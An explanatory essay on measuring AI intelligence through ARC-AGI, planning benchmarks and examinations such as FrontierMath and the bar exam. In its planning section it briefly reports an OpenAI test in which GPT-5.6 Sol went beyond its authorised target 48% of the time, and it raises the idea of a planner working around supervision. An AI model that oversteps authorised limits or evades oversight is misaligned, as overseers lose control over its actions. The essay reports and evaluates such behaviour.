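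| System | Steps of practice | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 100 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Built-in solution | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three programs play equally well. The slow learner needed ten times as many steps as the fast one but still scores half as high, because the formula measures information rather than steps. The third program scores zero because it had nothing to learn.

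### From grid puzzles to games

Chollet considered it impractical to measure everything a system already knows. He recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, and designed a test in which only a short list of basic knowledge would help. He took the list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people are born expecting. The list covers objects that hold together and persist, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and simple geometry such as inside and outside. The tasks therefore contain no words, arrows, or pictures of real things such as cats.

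The test, now known as ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows about three input grids, each paired with the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. In one puzzle, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has three attempts to produce the correct output, including its size and the colour of every cell. The format resembles Raven's Progressive Matrices, a 1930s test of human reasoning with unfamiliar patterns. Every puzzle has a different rule, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. He set no precise human baseline, reporting only that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation puzzles without training.

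The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format as those in ARC-AGI-1 but require more steps of reasoning. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), more than 400 untrained people helped test that every puzzle was solvable. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

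ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and must work out what the controls do and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The designers again tried to require only Core Knowledge, so they avoided conventions such as green meaning "go". They also had a program play at random for a million steps to check that nobody could get past the later levels by luck.

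Version 3 scores how many actions a player takes to finish each level, compared with a human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the level score is calculated by dividing the human's number of actions by the AI's and squaring the result. If the human took 10 actions, an AI that takes 100 gets 1%, and one that takes 20 gets 25%. Under the launch rules, beating the human earned no bonus. Later levels carry more weight, as *Schema* (2026) describes, and the final score is an average over games. Thinking doesn't count as an action, but restarting a level does, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve* (2026). The foundation chose to measure actions partly because a system that tries everything blindly will use many of them.

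The Decoder reported at launch that the human baseline was set by the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's September analysis, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, instead describes it as the median number of actions among players who finished the level, which is an easier target. About 500 members of the public took part. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game was solved by someone, not that each person solved all of them.

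### Scores since 2019

Scores on all three versions rose from very low to nearly perfect, and each rise took less time than the one before. The 2020 competition winner solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%, from programs that continued training on each puzzle's examples during the test. The 2025 winner on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. Commercial models, which are not bound by the same restrictions, had scored higher by 20 November 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists several at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

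When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1% on it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the same kind of minimal harness, about twice the previous record. According to Faisal, the best score on that harness by December was 81.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% on that harness and 100% with OpenAI's own memory features.

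High scores on the older versions of ARC-AGI do not guarantee a high score on the newest. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Working out a rule from examples on the page may be a different skill from working one out by experiment. Or developers may have had more time to prepare their models for the older format.

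### Astra's two scores

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected to the low score the foundation had given GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. OpenAI ran the model with two settings of its own. One retained the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised older material when the conversation became too long. Sol's score rose to 38.3%.

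Chollet largely accepted the complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers general settings available to every customer fair, but not software made for the benchmark. An experiment with Duke University shows why he rules out custom software. An earlier Claude model with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In Chollet's terms, the developers had put their own solution into the system's priors.

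The foundation then tested Astra in both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, at about $19,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. Losing its hidden reasoning between moves evidently held Astra back much more than any lack of reasoning effort.

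Astra scored 62.7% with a simple note-taking system that any company's model could use, so this is the right figure for comparing it with its rivals. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, a setup closer to what a customer can buy. Neither score measures the model alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though Sol earned that score on the Standard harness.

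OpenAI reasonably argues that the adapter is fairer to the model, since people do not forget their thoughts after each move. The foundation replies that a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, which provides all the information needed to solve each game. The higher figure matters more for a safety decision because it comes from the more capable system, which is the one people will use.

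With the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, the foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even on games that AI could solve. It now says that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

At launch, however, the foundation said that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has matched people's efficiency on one family of games. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation says they do not capture the open-endedness of the real world. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will focus on inventing new ideas.

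### Objections to the measure

ARC-AGI scores are not calculated with Chollet's formula. Nobody has computed the formula for a real model, and it cannot be computed exactly because, like Legg and Hutter's, it uses Kolmogorov complexity. The tests instead use puzzles that need only Core Knowledge, which is meant to hold priors constant. This works if a model's other knowledge gives it no advantage. Version 3 does measure experience, by counting actions, but it excludes whatever the model learned in training.

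This omission affects the verdict on Astra. Joscha Bach complains that today's models have to read most of the internet, which makes them look like extremely slow learners, while ARC-AGI-3 makes Astra look faster than the typical person. Chollet's formula would put Astra somewhere in between, because it would leave out most of what Astra has read but count whatever helps with video games, and nobody knows how much that is.

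Developers can also add to that knowledge deliberately. A company can have a model invent thousands of ARC-style puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the same number-to-colour mapping as ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a tiny model built around the structure of the puzzles and trained on nothing else. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation set after roughly four hours of training on one chip, but managed only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. The model's skill clearly came from specialised design and training, which Chollet created ARC to keep from raising scores.

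The foundation responds by making its private games unlike the public ones and continuing to release new versions. It required every game in version 3 to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. This makes it harder to raise a score by training on known games, but a developer can still train a model to explore unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes suggestive evidence from Witness, a private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. This is consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, although the results can't show what data Anthropic used. The same doubt applies to Astra, which OpenAI released more than five months after the format became public.

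Whether learning to explore unfamiliar games is a useful general skill depends on how well it transfers to other work. Under Chollet's own guidelines, a benchmark's designers should establish how strongly success on it correlates with success at real tasks. The foundation argues that ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that these models later proved useful for programming. That is a reasonable point in the tests' favour, but one case doesn't establish a correlation.

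Some of the evidence points the other way. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved long-standing mathematical problems when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra then did far better than Sol on that benchmark's games, despite ranking below it on the workplace tasks in GDPval-AA.

### Abilities acquired after an evaluation

A safety assessor usually tests a list of dangerous skills and records which ones a system has. That record is most reliable for a system that cannot learn. A fast learner might fail a test involving an unfamiliar industrial control system on Monday and pass it on Friday, after reading the manual and practising on a copy. Chollet's conception of intelligence draws attention to this possibility, which a list of present skills leaves out.

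Astra showed a small-scale version of this in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game, it began with a program for finding its way around, then added one for fighting and another for predicting patrol movements. Such learning is less worrying if it disappears at the end of a session, as Forrester says Astra's does. But a customer who saves the programs and notes can give them to the model next time, so an assessor needs to know what the harness will preserve after release.

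An assessor could measure how efficiently a system learns by testing it on a dangerous task, giving it the documents and practice that a determined user could provide, and testing it again. The number of attempts it needs also matters, because someone watching a computer network has more chances to notice an intruder that fails a thousand times before it succeeds than one that succeeds on its third attempt.

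However, a low score for learning does not mean that a system is safe. The third program in the example scored zero but played as well as the others, and a program built with a complete method for breaking into hospital computers would also score zero for learning that task.

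## Intelligence as reasoning and planning

Reasoning means drawing conclusions that follow from premises. If a clinic closes on Mondays and today is Monday, you can infer that it is closed without going there. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It depends on reasoning because a planner has to work out what each action would change before taking it. Bostrom's definition of intelligence consists almost entirely of these two abilities, and many people treat them as the core of intelligence because they let someone act sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

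Safety researchers watch planning in particular because serious harm usually takes many steps. Someone who wants to steal a hospital's records has to find a weakness in its network, get in, avoid detection and copy the files. A model that only answers questions needs a person to organise these steps, but a model that plans well may not. Planning would also matter if a system's goals conflicted with its developer's, because its plan could include getting around supervision.

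### How to check a plan

Blocksworld, a standard problem in AI planning research, is about rearranging stacks of blocks on a table. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists its four actions: picking up a block from the table, putting it down, stacking it on another block and unstacking it. The planner can hold only one block at a time and cannot lift a block that has another on top. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) includes a small example, which looks like this with simpler names for the blocks:

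- Start: A is on B, B is on C, and C and D are on the table.
- Goal: C is on A, and B is on D.

Six actions solve it:

1. Unstack A from B.
2. Put A on the table.
3. Unstack B from C.
4. Stack B on D.
5. Pick up C.
6. Stack C on A.

No plan is shorter, because three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. A careless planner might stack A on D at the second step. The rules allow this, but A would then be in the way when B needs to go on D.

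A program can check any proposed plan, so nobody has to judge whether it looks sensible. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) reads each action, tests whether the rules allow it in the current state, and compares the final state with the goal. If the careless planner goes on to unstack B and tries to stack it on D, the checker rejects that fourth action.

The checker needs a formal description of the world, usually in Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which someone has to write and may get wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify what AI agents do, reports that language models usually get PDDL's grammar right, but captured the intended meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time on one benchmark. A checker with a faulty description can approve a harmful plan, which limits any scheme for checking an agent's plans before it acts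 in a real office.

### From PlanBench to competition problems

From 2022, Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and his colleagues used problems like this one to argue that language models could not plan. Their benchmark, PlanBench, included Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' plans often looked plausible but failed the check, especially when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. Follow-up work found that models made their plans worse by criticising them, while feedback from a reliable external checker made them better. Reasoning models later did much better, but o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, recognised only 27% of the Blocksworld problems that had no solution.

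Those findings are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, including some Blocksworld problems with hundreds of blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program, which had half an hour for each problem.

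Gemini's lead was uneven. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, against the program's 23, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, against 31. The conventional programs also need far less computing power, since they run on a single processor core while the language models need large clusters of chips. Any valid plan counted as a solution in this comparison, but conventional planners keep a clear advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

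Models can also write good plans but perform badly when they act step by step. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models tasks in ordinary English, with a hidden PDDL description to check every step. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model had to write a complete plan in advance. When the models acted one step at a time and could inspect the situation first, none solved more than 40%. Acting should have been no harder, because a model could have written a plan first and then followed it. Instead, the models changed the situation far more often than they inspected it, and one forbidden action ended the attempt. They also recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of attempts. The models included the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so these figures are a poor guide to the best current systems, but they show why a good written plan is weak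 evidence of what an agent will do.

### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a much more pessimistic study of reasoning models. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was a form of Blocksworld. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

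Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with versions that did not reason at length. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain level of complexity.

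*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) blamed the design of the experiments. Lawsen says the model Claude Opus wrote most of this reply, which made three main objections. The first was that output limits kept models from writing out long solutions. Each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens can list a solution for only about 12 disks. Some models also stopped early and wrote that the pattern continues.

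This explains little of the collapse. Most models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. Shojaee and colleagues reply in their revised paper that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came at around move 40, long before the models ran out of tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with a token budget that no answer used up, and also concluded that token limits were not the main problem.

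Lawsen's second objection was right. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs of actors and agents when the boat holds three, yet the Apple researchers had counted models as failing those cases. They now consider only smaller groups, and point out that models mostly failed once there were three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), a later replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly supports both sides. It used only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but had much more trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find. On the Tower of Hanoi, the model began to fail at around eight disks, even when the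 researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

The third objection was that listing thousands of moves tests patience more than understanding. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs probably appear in the training data, and that a student who uses software in an integration exam has not shown that they understand integration.

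### Reliability over many steps

Part of the collapse happens because errors compound. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. A 20-step plan therefore succeeds 36% of the time at 95% reliability per step, and 82% of the time at 99%.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 255 steps (eight-disk Hanoi) | Steps before success falls below 50% |
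|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.0002% | 13 |
| 99% | 82% | 8% | 68 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 77% | 692 |

A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve the five-disk Hanoi puzzle, with 31 moves, 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. On a graph this would look like a sudden loss of ability, although the model is equally good at every move. Improving from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but the table shows that it lets the model complete plans ten times as long.

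A constant error rate does not explain two of the results in the Apple study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10, and models reasoned less as puzzles got harder.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether the failures lay in planning or in execution, meaning carrying out a plan correctly. In a task that required no planning, they gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which word to look up next, and asked them to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but lost the correct total within 15 turns more than half the time. Models also made more new mistakes when the researchers put wrong totals into the earlier conversation. Reasoning models did not have this weakness, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go. These results, and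 the Apple finding that supplying the method made no difference, suggest that many of the Hanoi failures were failures of execution.

Error correction can make a model much more reliable on tasks with many steps. Suppose a model with 95% reliability per step has a checker that catches every mistake before it takes effect, and the model can retry once. A step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, so 20 steps succeed 95% of the time instead of 36%. If the checker catches only four in five mistakes, they succeed 79% of the time. Without a checker, the model could answer each step three times and take the majority answer, which would raise the success rate to 86% if the errors were independent. Voting does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

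*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took voting much further, using it to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Separate model calls voted on each move. Most moves needed only a few rounds, though one needed 18. The result demonstrates reliable execution rather than skill at finding new plans, because the puzzle's solution method is well known.

An assessor therefore cannot treat a low success rate on long tasks as a fixed limit, since a user may be able to raise it by adding a checker or a majority vote over several attempts. Mistakes can be corrected only if they can be noticed and undone. For example, a programmer can rerun a failed test, but an intruder who sets off an alarm may not get a second attempt.

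### Process and outcome

Much of the argument over the Apple study confused outcome with process. A plan checker can show whether a system reaches the goal, but whether the system really reasons depends on how it produces the plan. Excluding programs from the Hanoi test makes sense for someone studying process. A delivery firm that only wants its parcels to arrive has no reason to exclude programs, and neither does an assessor who wants to know whether a model could break into the firm's computers.

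Process is harder to test. Researchers can read the reasoning a model writes, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld by putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch. But the written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) studied models trained on valid plans and found that this activity could distinguish allowed actions from forbidden ones, sometimes even when the probabilities the models gave the actions did not. This suggests that a model can represent some rules of its world without using them reliably.

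How a system solves problems matters to an assessor when it affects how well the system is likely to handle unfamiliar ones. Suppose two systems solve every delivery problem in a test, one by recalling similar solutions and the other by working out the consequences of each action. They will do equally well on familiar routes, but the system that relies on recall may fail when the depot moves or the firm starts using boats.

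Disguising a problem is a practical way to look for this difference. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in their 360 problems with a random string, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. GPT-4.1's score fell from 20 solved problems to none, GPT-5's from 205 to 152, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 245 to 231. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguise, so memory may have helped there. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved 134 problems, compared with 141 before the disguise. That is good evidence that its skill carries over to unfamiliar descriptions, at least for problems with clear rules. People who accept these results may still disagree about whether Gemini really reasons, but an assessor could ignore that disagreement unless it led to different predictions.

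### Planning and reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Corrêa and colleagues did not test Astra, but several newer benchmarks cover related skills. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on spatial relations, such as whether a path is unbroken or a rope is knotted. Models answer questions about a picture in the reasoning tasks and make a series of moves in the planning tasks. Astra scored 59.5% on reasoning and 49.8% on planning, against 24.3% and 19.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra answered 62% of the questions about knots correctly but untangled the ropes in only 21% of attempts. All 13 models scored higher on reasoning than on planning, though this may partly be because the planning tasks were harder. On the easier half of the benchmark, where human scores are available, even the strongest model did worse than people at both reasoning and planning.

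Astra also leads on long computer tasks, but by a smaller margin. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), it completed 37 of 77 tasks, and Sol completed 32. Astra's advantage came mainly from tasks that involved reconstructing software. On the 47 tasks based on published workflows, Sol completed 14 and Astra 13.

When Astra controls a robot, it can make the same kind of mistake as the careless Blocksworld planner. In one task described in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), Astra had to open a drawer and put a bowl inside. It opened the drawer, which blocked its way to the bowl. It had chosen the right subgoals but had not foreseen how the first would affect the second. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) is more positive. It reports that, with a well-designed harness and enough attempts, Astra comes close to a perfect score on many separate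 robotics benchmarks, but it still lists long-horizon reasoning and recovery from failure among the remaining problems.

Astra performs better when it reasons more, but the amount of reasoning is a poor guide to which model is better. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of interactive puzzles like those websites use to block bots, Astra's success rate rose from 67.2% at its lowest reasoning setting to 83.2% at its highest. In a comparison of models at medium effort, Astra was the strongest and used an average of 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved only 32% of the tasks.

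Astra planned better than Sol on most of the tests, but these results don't support the claim that it is "generally smarter than humans". The MindTopo result is evidence against that claim, and there is no human score to compare with Astra's on long computer tasks.

Safety also depends on what a model does when no permitted plan will work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives models difficult or impossible tasks and records whether they go beyond the authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about Astra's propensities, which planning scores do not measure, but it comes from the developer's own test.

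## Intelligence as success in examinations and academic problems

Licensing bodies use examinations to decide who may practise law or medicine, and AI developers use the same examinations to show how capable their models are. Most examinations come with only a list of correct answers, which a candidate can reach in ways the examiner did not intend, whereas a plan checker tests every step of a plan. Researchers have responded by setting increasingly hard questions, most recently problems that nobody had solved.

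### What a pass stands for

Suppose a pharmacology syllabus contains 2,000 facts and the examination tests 50 of them. A student who has learned 80% of the syllabus will get about 40 right. Since she could not know which 50 would come up, the examiner can infer from her score that she knows about 80% of the rest. The hospital that hires her makes the bolder inference that she can also do things the examination did not test, such as noticing that a patient's story does not fit his prescription. This second inference is usually correct for people, because someone who has learned that much pharmacology has normally also spent years reading carefully and watching pharmacists at work.

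Both inferences can fail for a language model, because it is trained on much of what people have written. Suppose a model can answer only 60% of new questions on the syllabus, but its training data contained the answers to 25 of the 50 exam questions. It gets those right, along with about 15 of the others, and also scores 40. The examiner would overestimate how well it can answer questions on the rest of the syllabus.

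The hospital's inference fails for a different reason. A model can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. Science News reported in early 2025 that models could answer doctoral-level science questions but still miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", a task no doctoral examiner would think to test. One study suggested that GPT-4 could diagnose patients better than doctors, but when researchers simulated real practice, comparable models did far worse than doctors.

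### GPT-4 and the bar examination

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that listed its marks on simulated versions of many professional and academic examinations. The most widely quoted was 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which aspiring lawyers take in many American states. OpenAI put this at around the top 10% of candidates, where the previous model, GPT-3.5, had been around the bottom 10%. The company described GPT-4 as performing at a human level on such tests, but conceded that it was less capable than people in many real situations. Some of its other marks were poor, including 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for American schools.

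In a 2024 paper, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez of MIT asked which candidates OpenAI had compared the model with. The 90th-percentile figure roughly matched results from February sittings in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and their marks are lower. Martínez estimated where GPT-4's score of 298 would fall among other groups.

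| Comparison group | Percentile overall | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | not estimated |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last row comes closest to comparing GPT-4 with qualified lawyers. The essays also resemble a lawyer's work more than the multiple-choice questions do, and GPT-4 scored lower on them than most people who passed. A score of 298 would still have been a comfortable pass, but "top 10%" gave a false impression of which test-takers GPT-4 had outscored.

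### Harder examinations

Older tests stopped distinguishing between models as scores approached full marks. In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, about 2,500 questions written by specialists in more than a hundred subjects. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, which partly explains why models scored under 10% at launch. By November 2025 Google was reporting 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

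FrontierMath is harder still, at least in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model can run code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, usually a number or a formula. It gets one point if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. On Tier 4, the most difficult set, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

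FrontierMath marks only the final answer, whereas the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, requires written proofs. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the olympiad. Asher (2025), writing in a forum for users of proof-checking software, noted that OpenAI's model had no internet access or other tools and about as much time as the students, though nobody outside the company knew how much computing power it had used. The problems were new that month, so the model could not have memorised their solutions.

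### How a mark can mislead

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. Nearly all had at least one weakness. Almost half of the definitions that designers gave of what they were measuring were contested, and only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models. On a test as short as Tier 4, a modest gap between two models may be luck, because each of its current 43 problems is worth 2.3 percentage points. The review excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the best known.

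Contamination occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, get into a model's training data. An early sign came in 2023, when the engineer Horace He tested GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Bean and colleagues cite a similar drop in scores when researchers tested models on new questions in the style of GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They add that a model can come to fit a test even if no questions leak, because developers keep whichever techniques raise the score.

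FrontierMath keeps most of its problems private, but OpenAI paid for its development and has the solutions to many of them. If those solutions were inflating OpenAI's scores, its models should do better on the problems it has than on the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* allows a rough check for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems over two runs. Five were among the 20 problems Epoch had withheld from OpenAI, and three were among the 28 OpenAI could see. Eight problems is a small sample, but leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern. Astra's score of 97.6% means it failed one problem, so it must have solved all but at most one of the withheld problems.

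Faulty questions were a larger problem for FrontierMath than leaked ones. Epoch AI first estimated from a sample that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count in June was 42%, after Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7. If all 19 of those faults had caused right answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on Tier 4.

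Even so, the errors explain little of the rise in scores since 2025. If errors were equally common among easy and hard problems, a model that scored 5% on the old Tier 4 would have scored about 8% without them. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post, says that scores generally rose after the correction while the order of the models stayed much the same. A faulty test can therefore still be useful for ranking models even when its scores are a poor measure of how much they can do. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, estimated in 2025 that published evidence also contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam.

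An examination with narrow content can mislead even when every answer is correct. The AIME, another American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score there would not predict how a model handles awkward ones. Examinations also present problems that someone has already identified and knows to be solvable, while at work people often have to find the problem and decide when to give up on it. For safety, what examinations leave out matters more than how difficult they are. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. It also takes a laboratory trial to find out whether a model that passes a written biology exam can help a novice do laboratory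 work.

As the bar examination showed, a claim about a model's performance can depend heavily on which humans it is compared with. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the 2025 review included a human comparison. Even a careful comparison can support either a headline that the model is ahead of humans or one that it is behind. In 2025, Epoch had eight teams of strong students and specialists attempt a sample of FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, more than the average team's 19% but less than the 35% that the teams solved between them.

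### Problems without an answer key

Open research problems avoid most of these weaknesses. A model cannot recall an answer that nobody has written down. A proof either works or fails, so grading does not depend on an answer key that could be wrong. The model is also compared with every mathematician who has tried the problem, which is a demanding standard when the problem is famous.

Someone has to check that a problem is really open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the list, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that he had missed.

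Seven months later OpenAI had a real result, a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of Astra. OpenAI said each result had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noticed that it had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Those two results therefore relied more on earlier work than OpenAI's announcement implied, although those papers did not contain the finished proofs.

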